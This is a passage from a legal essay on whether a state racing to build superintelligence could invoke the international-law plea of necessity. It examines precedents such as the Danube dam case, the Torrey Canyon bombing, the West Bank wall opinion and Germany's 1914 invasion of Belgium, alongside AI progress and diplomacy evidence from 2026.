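Hungary failed to prove the peril it claimed. The judges relied on what Hungary had known and written in 1989, and did not decide which side had the better science, though both had filed "an impressive amount of scientific material". Hungary's deputy prime minister told his Czechoslovak counterpart that the risk was unacceptable, but that nobody could say for certain the harm would follow. A committee of the Academy of Sciences reported that June that a trustworthy forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after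 the Gabčíkovo works were complete.

The court then looked at each site. The dangers from the reservoir above Nagymaros depended on how much the plants would run at peak hours, and the two governments had not yet agreed on the operating rules. The threat to Budapest's wells looked more serious and pressing. But dredging for building materials had already deepened that stretch of river before 1980, so the project could not be the only cause. Around Gabčíkovo, the damage would have come mostly from slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess.

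The court also found that Hungary had other means of protecting itself. It could have regularly tipped gravel into the river below Nagymaros, or supplied Budapest with treated river water to drink. Treatment would have cost more, but the court said cost was not decisive. The Dunakiliti dam was in Hungary, which gave Hungary some control over how much water reached the old river bed. The treaty let Hungary take extra water in return for a smaller share of the electricity. Talks that might have changed the project were also still under way.

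Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if it had proven the peril, because it had helped to bring the situation about. It had signed the treaty after many technical studies. It later asked to slow the work, then asked to speed it up, and three months after that stopped it. The judges acknowledged that Hungary's profound political changes in 1989 made a consistent policy harder, but they still held its conduct against it. A government that had spent years accelerating an AI race would be open to the same objection.

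Since Hungary's plea of necessity had already failed, the International Court of Justice did not decide whether Hungary had seriously harmed an essential interest of Czechoslovakia. Later in the judgment, it held that Czechoslovakia had also acted unlawfully by diverting the river. Taking control of a shared river was out of proportion to Hungary's breach, so it was not a lawful countermeasure. The court also held that the treaty remained in force.

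### When a peril is imminent

The court treated a peril as a risk, as distinct from damage that has already happened. But a state must establish that the peril existed when it acted, and "mere apprehension" of a possible peril is not enough. The peril must also be imminent. The court equated this with "immediacy" or "proximity" and said that it "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility'".

The court also accepted that a long-term peril can be imminent if the state establishes, when it acts, that the harm is "certain and inevitable". On this reasoning, if hydrologists could have shown in 1989 that Budapest's wells were bound to run dry in 2020, Hungary could have called the peril imminent 31 years in advance.

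A state can therefore prove imminence in two ways. It can show that an established danger is close in time, in which case the court did not expressly require certainty that the harm would happen. Or it can show that a distant harm is bound to come. These may differ less than they seem to, because the court doubted that the peril at Gabčíkovo was "sufficiently certain and therefore 'imminent'", which suggests that certainty always plays some part in imminence. But that passage was about a long-term danger, so a state facing a near one could argue that it needs to prove less.

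The International Law Commission (2007) softened the test slightly in its commentary on Article 25, adopted four years after the judgment. The Commission recognised that informed experts may disagree about whether there is a peril, for example over conservation or the safety of large structures. "A measure of uncertainty about the future" does not necessarily defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

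The allowance for uncertainty applies much more to what will happen next than to whether the danger exists. Engineers who find deep cracks in a dam may not know whether it will burst this spring, but they can show that it is in danger of bursting. Hungary's scientists were still asking for time to find out whether the project posed a danger.

The plea of necessity is judged on the evidence available at the time, which also matters for AI because the evidence changes every few months. A government that breaks an obligation on a guess cannot support its plea with proof that appears two years later, but if it acted on clear evidence, it should not lose the plea merely because the danger later passed.

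### How grave a peril must be

The dam case left open how grave a peril has to be. An older award, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Russian Claim for Interest on Indemnities* (1912), addresses that point. After the Russo-Turkish war of 1877–78, the Ottoman Empire promised to compensate Russian subjects for their losses. A Russian commission set the sum at about 6.2 million francs, and the empire took more than twenty years to pay almost all of it. Russia then demanded about 20 million francs in interest. The Ottoman government pleaded force majeure, although the ILC later regarded the argument as closer to necessity.

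The arbitrators accepted that the Ottoman Empire had faced wars and insurrections, and that foreigners controlled part of its finances. But Russia pointed out that in the same years the empire had raised loans at favourable rates and paid off a large part of its public debt, an estimated 350 million francs. The tribunal considered whether payment would threaten the empire's existence or "seriously compromise its internal or external situation", and rejected the plea. The empire won on a different ground, because Russia had for years accepted figures for the outstanding balance that included no interest.

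The phrase about the empire's "situation" suggests that a peril can be grave enough without threatening to destroy the state. A state racing to develop AI could in theory meet either standard, since few perils are graver than subjugation by a rival with superintelligence.

A government would have more trouble linking that peril to the duty it broke. The Ottoman Empire's payments to other creditors weakened its plea, and an opposing lawyer could make a similar argument about time. A government that had accepted a year's delay over planning permission for data centres could hardly claim that a month of safety testing would have been fatal.

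### Superiority or survival

A state racing to develop AI would also have to name the interest it was protecting. The law recognizes a wide range of interests. According to the International Law Commission, states have invoked necessity to protect the environment, the existence of the state and its people in an emergency, and the safety of civilians. Freedom from foreign domination surely qualifies too, but superiority in AI is harder to defend as an interest of this kind.

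Only one state can hold superiority over the others. If superiority were an essential interest of the United States, it would equally be one of China's, and each would be in peril whenever the other moved ahead. Each could then plead necessity against the other. Manton describes the defence as one for a state that breaks a duty owed to a "less imperilled State", which makes little sense when each faces the same peril from the other. Survival and security do not raise this problem, because two states can both survive and be secure.

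Advocates of racing would answer that only superiority can provide security against a superintelligent rival. They may be right, but superiority would then be only a means of protecting the interest, so the state would have to plead its survival or security and prove that losing the lead would endanger it. If losing the lead were enough, any state could plead necessity whenever a neighbour overtook it in shipbuilding or nuclear physics.

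A government might also plead an interest of the international community, saying that it was protecting the world from permanent rule by a dictatorship. But many other countries might prefer that nobody win the race, and the government could not assume that it spoke for them.

### Working out the probability of the peril

The peril described by a state racing to build superintelligence will occur only if a rival builds it first, the rival's lead proves decisive and lasts long enough to use, and the rival then uses that lead to destroy or subjugate the state.

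The probabilities below are invented, only to show how the steps combine. Each is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the four gives the probability of the whole sequence.

| Step (all figures invented) | Worried government | Alarmed government |
|---|---|---|
| The rival gets there first | 40% | 80% |
| Its lead is decisive | 40% | 80% |
| The lead lasts | 50% | 80% |
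| The rival uses it against the state | 50% | 80% |
| The whole sequence | 4% | 41% |

Officials in the alarmed government would feel fairly sure of each step, but by their own estimates the catastrophe would be less likely than not. To be 95% sure of the whole sequence, they would need to be almost 99% sure of each step.

No court has turned "certain and inevitable" into a percentage, but neither 4% nor 41% fits the phrase, so the plea fails on either estimate if superintelligence is still many years away. If it is only months away, the state can rely on the peril's proximity, though a 4% risk would probably still look like the kind of possibility that the court found insufficient. A 41% risk of subjugation within a year is much more serious, and a judge could hardly dismiss it as mere apprehension if good evidence supported both the probability and the timing.

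A government's own estimates are not evidence. Hungary's difficulty was that nobody could confidently estimate the probability of harm to the Danube, though the court never found that it was low.

The calculation also has to include how much the breach would reduce the risk. If the worried government's breach cuts the rival's chance of getting there first from 40% to 30%, the overall risk falls from 4% to 3%, and three-quarters of the peril remains. The government would then struggle to argue that its breach safeguarded anything.

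A government could shorten the sequence by pleading a different peril, that the rival will lose control of its own system and everyone will suffer. This argument does not require the rival to gain a decisive or lasting lead, but it is a poor argument for racing because a second hurried project adds another system that humans might lose control of.

### The evidence in late 2026

There is now much stronger evidence that highly capable AI is close. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to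 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studies this effect inside one leading company. Its main conclusion, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, according to the same summary.

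*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the AI Futures Project, sharply shortened the group's forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI is already accelerating one laboratory's research. Its contributors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

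These findings would help a racing state show proximity, for which Hungary had no comparable evidence. If the state broke an obligation in December 2026, it could cite measurements as well as forecasts to argue that the danger might be a year or two away.

However, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, so the weakness may not last.

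A court would find the Anthropic study difficult to use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Even the full version might not give a government evidence that "clearly" establishes anything.

Fast progress also does not show that a particular rival will get there first. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The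 estimate covers only two sites, and China could spread its work over many data centres or steal a finished American model, but the gap still counts against an American claim that China is about to win.

The same gap would help China if it pleaded necessity, because its rival has the larger data centre and far better access to advanced chips. Chinese lawyers could also quote American advocates of racing as evidence of what the United States might do with a decisive lead. On present evidence, then, the state that is behind has the better argument that its rival will win the race, although the leading state has more to lose from restraint.

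Whether anyone's lead would be decisive is much less clear. That depends largely on whether AI that improves AI would set off runaway growth, often called an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the Anthropic study strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an explosion.

Davidson describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort and so produces better AI. The loop could slow if researchers ran short of computing power for experiments. Progress has already doubled in speed without hitting that limit, which Davidson thinks rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. But the limit could still apply later, and an explosion is "far from inevitable". Mowshowitz is more alarmed and sees no clear bottleneck. Mowshowitz writes that, by a naive extrapolation,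 AI that fully drives its own improvement may be less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong.

Katzke and Futerman raised the obstacle of nuclear deterrence, which even an intelligence explosion might not overcome. METR's software tasks do not test whether AI could overcome it.

Time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so a state about seven months behind would have systems that manage tasks only a quarter as long as the leader's. But if it kept up the same pace, it would reach the leader's present level in seven months. The lead would matter most if the leader could do something irreversible in the meantime, such as disabling the other side's weapons, but nobody has measured whether it could. China's shortage of chips suggests that an American lead would last longer than a Chinese one.

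How a rival would use its lead depends on its intentions. A court would judge those from official statements, military plans and past conduct, since capability tests would not reveal them. On these later steps, a state racing to develop AI today is roughly where Hungary was in 1989, with serious reasons to worry and a need for more study.

### Whether a catastrophe needs less certainty

A state racing to develop AI would object that a standard suited to dams is too demanding when its existence is at stake. People insure their houses against fires they do not expect. A 4% chance of permanent subjugation may well be worse than the certainty of more expensive drinking water, and a state that waits until the peril is certain may no longer be able to act.

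Some legal authority supports this objection. The court described a peril as a kind of risk, and the International Law Commission noted that in cases of necessity the peril "will not yet have occurred". Due diligence also depends on the probability and severity of harm together, so a small chance of vast harm can already require precautions.

The dam judgment itself is less helpful to the racing state, because the International Court of Justice repeatedly refused to accept a peril's gravity as a substitute for imminence. It said that even if Hungary had proved a grave peril from the reservoir above Nagymaros, the peril would not have been imminent, and it took the same view of the Gabčíkovo sector. It then rejected the plea as a whole "without prejudging" how grave the perils were.

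There is good reason to keep the two requirements separate. A state that takes precautions mostly bears the burden itself, whereas a state that pleads necessity shifts the burden of its danger onto another state that may have done nothing wrong. If a sufficiently terrible outcome could excuse a breach at any probability, the requirement of imminence would mean very little, because almost any government can describe some path to its own destruction. The rival could also use the same argument, citing the racing state's project as the peril.

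The court's wording leaves some room for the objection when the danger is close, because it does not expressly require certainty in that case and the ILC accepts that experts may disagree. If an attack would destroy the state, a judge could reasonably tolerate more doubt about whether it will come, as long as the evidence clearly shows that the danger exists.

Suppose a government had proof that its rival possessed a working superintelligence, had successfully tested it against nuclear command systems and had drawn up plans to use it. The chance of an attack might still be below half, but the peril would be well established. If the government had only METR's trend and a forecast for 2027, it could show that a dangerous technology was probably close, but not that its rival was about to use that technology against it.

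## The Torrey Canyon, the West Bank wall and the "only way" test

A state that proves a grave and imminent peril must still show that breaking its obligation was "the only way" to protect itself. Governments and judges have considered this condition in cases involving a seal hunt, a wrecked oil tanker and a wall in the West Bank. A state racing to develop AI would probably not meet it today, because it can do most of that work without breaking any obligation, and because the United States and China have not yet seriously tested whether they could agree on limits.

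### The seal hunt of 1893 and the tanker of 1967

In 1892, a Russian cruiser seized three British sealing ships more than forty miles from the Commander Islands, as Sloane recounts in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012). The next year, Russia issued a decree to protect fur seals on the high seas, banning sealing within ten nautical miles of its coast and thirty nautical miles of the islands.

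With the hunting season about to open, Russia presented the ban as a stopgap until the two governments could negotiate a settlement. Britain eventually accepted the zones but insisted that the arrangement apply only to the future.

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran onto submerged rocks off Cornwall, just outside British territorial waters. Britain tried several times to contain the oil and keep it off the coast. When those efforts failed, it bombed the wreck to burn the oil still on board. No state protested the bombing. The British government gave no legal justification for it, saying only that the danger was extreme and that all other means had failed.

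The International Law Commission (ILC) cites both episodes in support of Article 25, but Sloane doubts that either involved a plea of necessity. The Russian minister compared the seizures to force majeure and self-defence, and Britain made no legal argument at all. Sloane also thinks the treaty that states concluded in 1969, after the bombing, counts against the ILC's reading. It dealt with oil spills from ships in distress, and it suggests that states preferred agreed rules to letting each threatened state judge for itself. Under the treaty, a coastal state may act against a foreign ship on the high seas, but must normally consult the ship's home state first.

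Sloane is probably right about what the two governments meant, so the episodes are weak evidence that necessity is part of customary international law. They are more useful as examples of emergency action that other governments tolerated. Britain bombed the wreck only after less drastic measures had failed. Russia acted early because it faced a real deadline, but it presented the ban as temporary and offered to replace it with an agreement.

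### The wall in the West Bank

In 2002 Israel began building a barrier of fences and concrete walls, much of it inside the occupied West Bank. Israel said it needed the barrier to stop attacks on its civilians. The United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for an advisory opinion on the legal consequences, and the court gave it in July 2004.

The wall's route seriously harmed Palestinians. According to a report the court quoted, residents of Qalqiliya, a city of 40,000, could enter and leave only through one military checkpoint, open from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. The first phase of building destroyed about 10,000 hectares of fertile farmland, according to estimates in other reports. The court found that building the wall along this route violated human rights treaties and the law of occupation.

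The court then considered whether necessity could excuse those violations. In paragraph 140 it said it was "not convinced" that building the wall "along the route chosen" was the only means of protecting Israel's interests against the peril. In the next paragraph it acknowledged that Israel faced "numerous indiscriminate and deadly acts of violence" and had the right, "and indeed the duty", to protect its citizens by lawful measures. Israel's plea therefore failed only on the choice of means, whereas Hungary had lost its case over the Danube dam mainly because it could not prove a peril.

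The words about the route matter because the court was judging a particular wall. It did not rule that Israel could never build one, and a wall on Israel's own territory would have raised far fewer legal problems. Nine days earlier, Israel's High Court of Justice had ordered changes to parts of the route near Jerusalem. That court accepted that the barrier had a security purpose, but found that those parts harmed Palestinian villagers out of proportion to the security they added.

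The opinion gives little guidance for later cases. The court dealt with the "only way" condition in one sentence and never named the alternative it had in mind. Scobbie, in *Smoke, Mirrors and Killer Whales*, finds its reasoning sparse in places and assumes that the judges bargained hard over the wording to reach near unanimity. The court also had limited evidence. Israel refused to appear and filed a document that disputed the court's jurisdiction and set out its security reasons, according to Adalah, a legal centre for the rights of Palestinians in Israel. Its absence did not help its case, since a state that pleads necessity bears the burden of proof. A state racing to develop AI could lose in the same way if it kept its intelligence about a rival secret.

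Sloane also criticizes the authorities on necessity more broadly, as circular. In 1997 the ICJ cited only the ILC's draft to show that the plea was part of custom. The ILC then cited the court in support of Article 25, and in 2004 the court applied Article 25 without examining what states do. This weakens the case that necessity is custom. But a state racing to develop AI could not use this criticism to escape the "only way" condition, because the older practice that Sloane would substitute for Article 25 was even stricter and allowed the plea only when a state's security was at stake.

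### What counts as another way

Under the ILC's commentary on Article 25, the plea fails if other lawful means are available, "even if they may be more costly or less convenient", so Hungary could not rely on the expense of treating Budapest's drinking water. In an AI race, a state could not excuse itself by citing the cost of securing a laboratory or the irritation of researchers waiting for safety tests.

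The alternatives a state must consider also include cooperation with other states, whether directly or through international organisations, such as protecting a fishery through the regional body that manages it. A state racing to develop AI would therefore have to show that neither diplomacy nor its own defensive measures would have been enough.

Necessity also excuses only what is strictly necessary. Suppose a government proved that it had no time for a long consultation with its neighbours about a dangerous project. Necessity would excuse it for shortening the consultation, or perhaps for skipping it, but not for also failing to assess the risks or for refusing to consult anyone about later projects.

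The ILC commentary mentions the cost and convenience of alternatives but not how effective they must be. If any partial protection counted, almost no plea could succeed, because a state in danger can nearly always do something else that helps a little. If an alternative had to be as effective as the breach, a state could reject any lawful measure that was slightly less effective. A sensible middle position is that an alternative counts if it would reduce the danger enough that it was no longer grave and imminent. A judge would also have to consider the alternatives together, since measures that are inadequate alone may be enough in combination.

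Whatever the standard is, it should also apply to the breach. If a racing state's own plan might fail, the state can hardly dismiss better defences because they might fail too.

This is a serious problem for a plan to build superintelligence first. Bombing the *Torrey Canyon* burned the oil, but winning the race protects a state only if it can control what it builds, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. On 29 November 2026 the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, wrote to the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can make more capable systems safe.

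A government could fairly answer that necessity does not require certain success, and that bombing the Torrey Canyon might have failed too. But it would still need some evidence that it could probably control its own AI system, and that evidence would be weaker if the obligation it broke was a duty to test whether it could.

### What a racing state can do lawfully

A judge would first ask why the state could not race to develop AI within the law. No treaty in force restricts the training of AI models, so a state that breaks the law gains only the time it saves over racing lawfully, which will often be a matter of weeks.

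By a rough calculation, safety tests may reduce the leading state's lead only slightly. Suppose the duty of due diligence requires tests that delay its next model by six weeks, while its rival does not pause. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, six weeks is about 0.38 of a doubling, so the tasks that the rival's systems can complete would become about 1.3 times as long (2^0.38). If the leading state began seven months ahead, it would still be more than five and a half months ahead after the tests.

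The answer changes if the two states are almost level, because six weeks might then decide who reaches superintelligence first. Even so, the state would have to show that being first by a few weeks mattered, and that it could not have made up the time lawfully, for example by buying more computing power. If a future treaty limited AI, lawful racing would no longer be an alternative, because the treaty would forbid racing.

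Better security for AI models is another alternative. A rival that cannot build a leading model may be able to steal one by copying its weights, the numbers a model learns during training. A government can require laboratories to restrict access to the weights, screen their staff and keep the most dangerous systems off the internet, without needing another state's consent or breaching any obligation. This option weakens a necessity plea by the United States in particular, because its lead in computing power makes theft one of the likelier ways for China to catch up. Better security would do much less for a state that is already behind and fears what the leader will build.

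A state can also prepare its defences, as Britain has begun to do. Its latest budget provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A planned law would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, also ordered a review of every department's defences after an attack on the welfare ministry that appeared to involve AI tools.

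These measures are lawful and available now, but they respond to today's attacks, and nobody knows whether they would work against superintelligence. A racing state would therefore call them useless, but it would need evidence, such as tests in which AI systems defeated well-prepared defenders. It would also have to explain why it could not protect its nuclear deterrent, which a rival would have to overcome to gain a decisive lead. Isolating submarines and command systems from outside networks might preserve that deterrent without breaking any obligation.

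Negotiated limits could remove much more of the danger because they would also restrain the rival, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. The United States and China have no agreed system for inspecting each other's data centres or counting each other's chips, so a verified limit, unlike better locks, is not available today. Either government could still propose one and offer to open some of its own sites to inspectors.

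### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. The first, in Beijing in May, covered AI guardrails and ended without a signed agreement, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

At the second summit, in Washington in September, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed only to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss how they might notify each other of incidents. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments". On either account, neither country promised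 to slow its AI development.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

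If both governments kept to the Shenzhen understanding, it would reduce the danger of an AI system starting a major attack by itself. It would not stop either country from gaining a decisive lead, or a human from ordering the other country's subjugation. The disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open after the meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

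Britain hopes to conclude a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Under Burnham's proposal, people would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in. Developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check how they managed those risks, and governments would keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. So far the compact is only an aim and commits nobody. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

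At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that states also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

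A Secretary-General can ask states to negotiate but cannot require them to, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Every country can already discuss AI at the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first meeting, in Geneva in July, was "not intended to forge a treaty", according to GDN Online, and a second should follow in New York in 2027.

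On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, so neither could rely on the other to follow the Call.

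### When the rival refuses

A racing state would argue that three summits without a binding limit show that cooperation has failed and that the state has to protect itself. The ILC asks whether other means were "available", and a racing state would say that a treaty is not available to a government whose rival will not sign it. On this view, a treaty is also little use if the rival would sign and then cheat, because the honest party would slow down alone.

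The argument is right in principle. If the mere possibility of an agreement always defeated the plea, a dangerous state could stop its victims from acting by keeping them in talks indefinitely. Russia did not wait for Britain's consent before protecting the seals, and Britain did not have to keep trying to contain the oil once its efforts had failed.

But a rival's refusal rules out only measures that need the rival's agreement. The state can still secure its models, strengthen its defences and race within the law, and it must show that those measures together would not have been enough.

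The state must also have made a real attempt to reach agreement. At the September summit, according to Mills, Trump said he intended to "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, while Xi called publicly for AI to remain "under human control". *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Trump gathered company leaders the same month to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. An American lawyer would struggle to argue on this record that China had ruled out an agreement. China could quote Xi's words, but his call for human control was general and did not offer to limit anything, so the United States could fairly reply that China had made no specific proposal for it to refuse.

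Distrust is a better reason for rejecting an agreement, since a broken promise could be worse than none. But verification is meant to address distrust, so a government that says its rival would cheat should be able to show that it proposed inspections and the rival rejected them, or that experts found no inspection system able to catch cheating in time. Otherwise each state could refuse to negotiate because it expected the other to cheat, and both could then claim they had no alternative.

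No court has set out what a state must show to prove that it tried and failed to reach an agreement. The cases suggest that a judge would look for a specific written offer, made before the breach, on terms the rival could accept without giving up its security. An offer of equal limits with inspections on both sides would be more convincing than a demand that the rival stop first. The rival would need a reasonable time to answer, though this could be short if the danger was close. Hungary's plea was weakened partly because talks that might have changed the dam project were still going on when it stopped work. The American and Chinese dialogue on AI was also still going on in December 2026.

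A state with no time to negotiate could follow Russia's example and offer to negotiate when it acted. It would need a deadline as definite as the opening of a hunting season, and a forecast that superintelligence may arrive in 2027 is much less definite. Making an offer also takes little effort, so a government would find it hard to explain why it had not made one months earlier.

Suppose a government proposes in January that it and its rival cap the size of their AI systems and admit inspectors to their largest data centres. It asks a third country to mediate. The rival rejects the plan in March, and satellite images then show that the rival is secretly building a large new site. The government has already tightened security at its laboratories, and it has evidence that its defences would not hold. It breaks one obligation for three months and keeps its offer open throughout. The government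 could seriously argue that it had no other way. It could not seriously argue this by citing failed summits at which it had proposed nothing.

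## The Caroline, the invasion of Belgium and the interests of other states

Even a state with no other way to save itself may not seriously harm the essential interests of other states or the international community, or breach a peremptory norm. These limits are a response to an older doctrine that put a state's survival before everyone else's rights. Germany relied on that doctrine most notoriously when it invaded Belgium in 1914. The case for racing to superintelligence depends on similar reasoning.

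### The burning of the Caroline

Early writers on international law treated self-preservation as a natural right of states. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, thought a starving nation could make its neighbours sell it food at a fair price, and take the food by force if they refused. Sloane recounts that governments used the same idea. In the *Chichester* affair of 1829, Mexico detained a British ship to stop information from reaching a Spanish squadron that was expected to attack. The British government's own lawyer advised that Mexico could do this, because self-preservation was the "first and paramount duty of every Nation".

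The best-known case began eight years later. Rebels against British rule in Canada had occupied Navy Island in the Niagara River, and American sympathisers were using a steamer, the *Caroline*, to supply them. On the night of 29 December 1837, British forces crossed into New York, boarded the ship, set it on fire and let it drift towards Niagara Falls. Sloane writes that the raid killed and injured several Americans, while the University of Alabama Press mentions only one death.

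Britain's minister in Washington, Henry Fox, called the ship's conduct "piratical". According to Forcese's *Impasse*, Britain produced a sworn statement from an American whom the raiders had captured. He said that the ship belonged to the rebels and carried their provisions, and that its crew expected to ferry more men to the island the next day.

In April 1841 Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Even then, he added, Britain could do no more than the necessity required. The British government accepted that only a "strong overpowering necessity" could justify entering another country's territory, but maintained that the raid met the test. The two governments settled the affair in 1842 by agreeing on the principle and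 leaving the facts in dispute.

The International Law Commission (ILC) regards the *Caroline* as a plea of necessity from a time when the law on force was very different, and Sloane largely agrees. Lawyers often cite it as authority for striking first in self-defence, but international law did not yet forbid war in general, so there was no ban for self-defence to be an exception to. The raid was also not really a first strike, since the ship was already carrying men and supplies to an armed rebellion.

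The Caroline case therefore gives little support to a state that fears what a rival's AI might do in future. Such a state would also struggle to meet Webster's requirement that the necessity leave "no moment for deliberation" if it has spent years planning and funding a race.

### Germany's plea in 1914

Prussia and other powers had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839 and Luxembourg's in 1867, and the German Empire inherited Prussia's promises. On 2 August 1914, at war with Russia and about to fight France, Germany occupied Luxembourg. The same day it told Belgium that French troops were preparing to advance across Belgian territory. It asked for free passage and promised to leave after the war and pay for any damage. Belgium refused, and German troops invaded on 4 August.

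That afternoon the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told parliament that Germany was acting in self-defence and that "necessity knows no law". He admitted that the invasion broke international law, and he promised to make good the wrong once Germany had reached its military goals. He said that France could wait but Germany could not.

Much of this could come from a speech in favour of racing to superintelligence. The government says it has intelligence about a rival's plans and that delay would be fatal. A third country that has done nothing wrong stands in the way, and the government promises to compensate it after the victory.

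The ILC calls Germany's invasion of Belgium perhaps "the classic case" of abusing necessity. The plea would clearly fail under Article 25, but its flaw under the older doctrine is harder to identify. Sloane notes that the early writers never weighed a state's peril against the damage it did to others. If the state's existence was at stake, its right to preserve itself prevailed. Critics could dispute whether Germany was in such danger, but the doctrine gave them no basis for objecting that Belgium's independence mattered just as much.

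Claims like this turned many writers against necessity altogether. According to the ILC, writers began to oppose the plea in the nineteenth century, when governments abused it by linking it to supposed "fundamental rights" of states, and more writers opposed it in the twentieth. Most still accepted that the plea existed in some form.

In the ILC's first draft on necessity, Roberto Ago tried to save the plea by separating it from self-preservation, insisting that the two concepts were "in no way identical". Sloane thinks the old precedents contradict him, since almost all of them concern a state's security or existence. Sloane is probably right about the history, but Ago's distinction was still worth making. If survival is only one essential interest among several, and other states have essential interests too, a government cannot establish necessity just by declaring that its survival is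 at stake.

### How Article 25 protects other states

Sloane explains the change with the example of people starving in a lifeboat, one of whom kills another to survive. One defence is that ordinary law no longer applies in such conditions, so each person may do whatever survival requires. The other is that the killing was the lesser evil, because one death prevented several. The old doctrine of necessity resembles the first defence. Article 25 resembles the second, which obliges the killer to count the victim's life as well. (In 1884 an English court rejected even the second defence, when two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy.)

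The text of Article 25 and the ILC's commentary differ on whether competing interests are weighed against each other. Read literally, the text involves no weighing. The plea fails if the breach seriously impairs another state's essential interest, however much the acting state stands to lose. Under the commentary, the interest at stake must outweigh all other considerations "on a reasonable assessment of the competing interests", and not merely in the acting state's opinion. On that reading, the plea might succeed in an extreme case even if the state seriously harmed another to save something far more important.

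Germany's defense fails under both the text and the commentary, because its military position did not outweigh Belgium's independence. A state that could prove it faced annihilation would much prefer the commentary's version. No court has had to choose between the two, but one might well follow the text, because the injured state may be entirely innocent and so have a strong claim not to be harmed for another state's safety.

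In many disputes the condition is easy to meet. Sloane points out that a delay in paying interest could hardly have impaired an essential interest of Russia, so the Ottoman Empire might have done better under Article 25 than it did in 1912. The owners of the *Torrey Canyon* lost little when it was bombed, because the ship was already a wreck.

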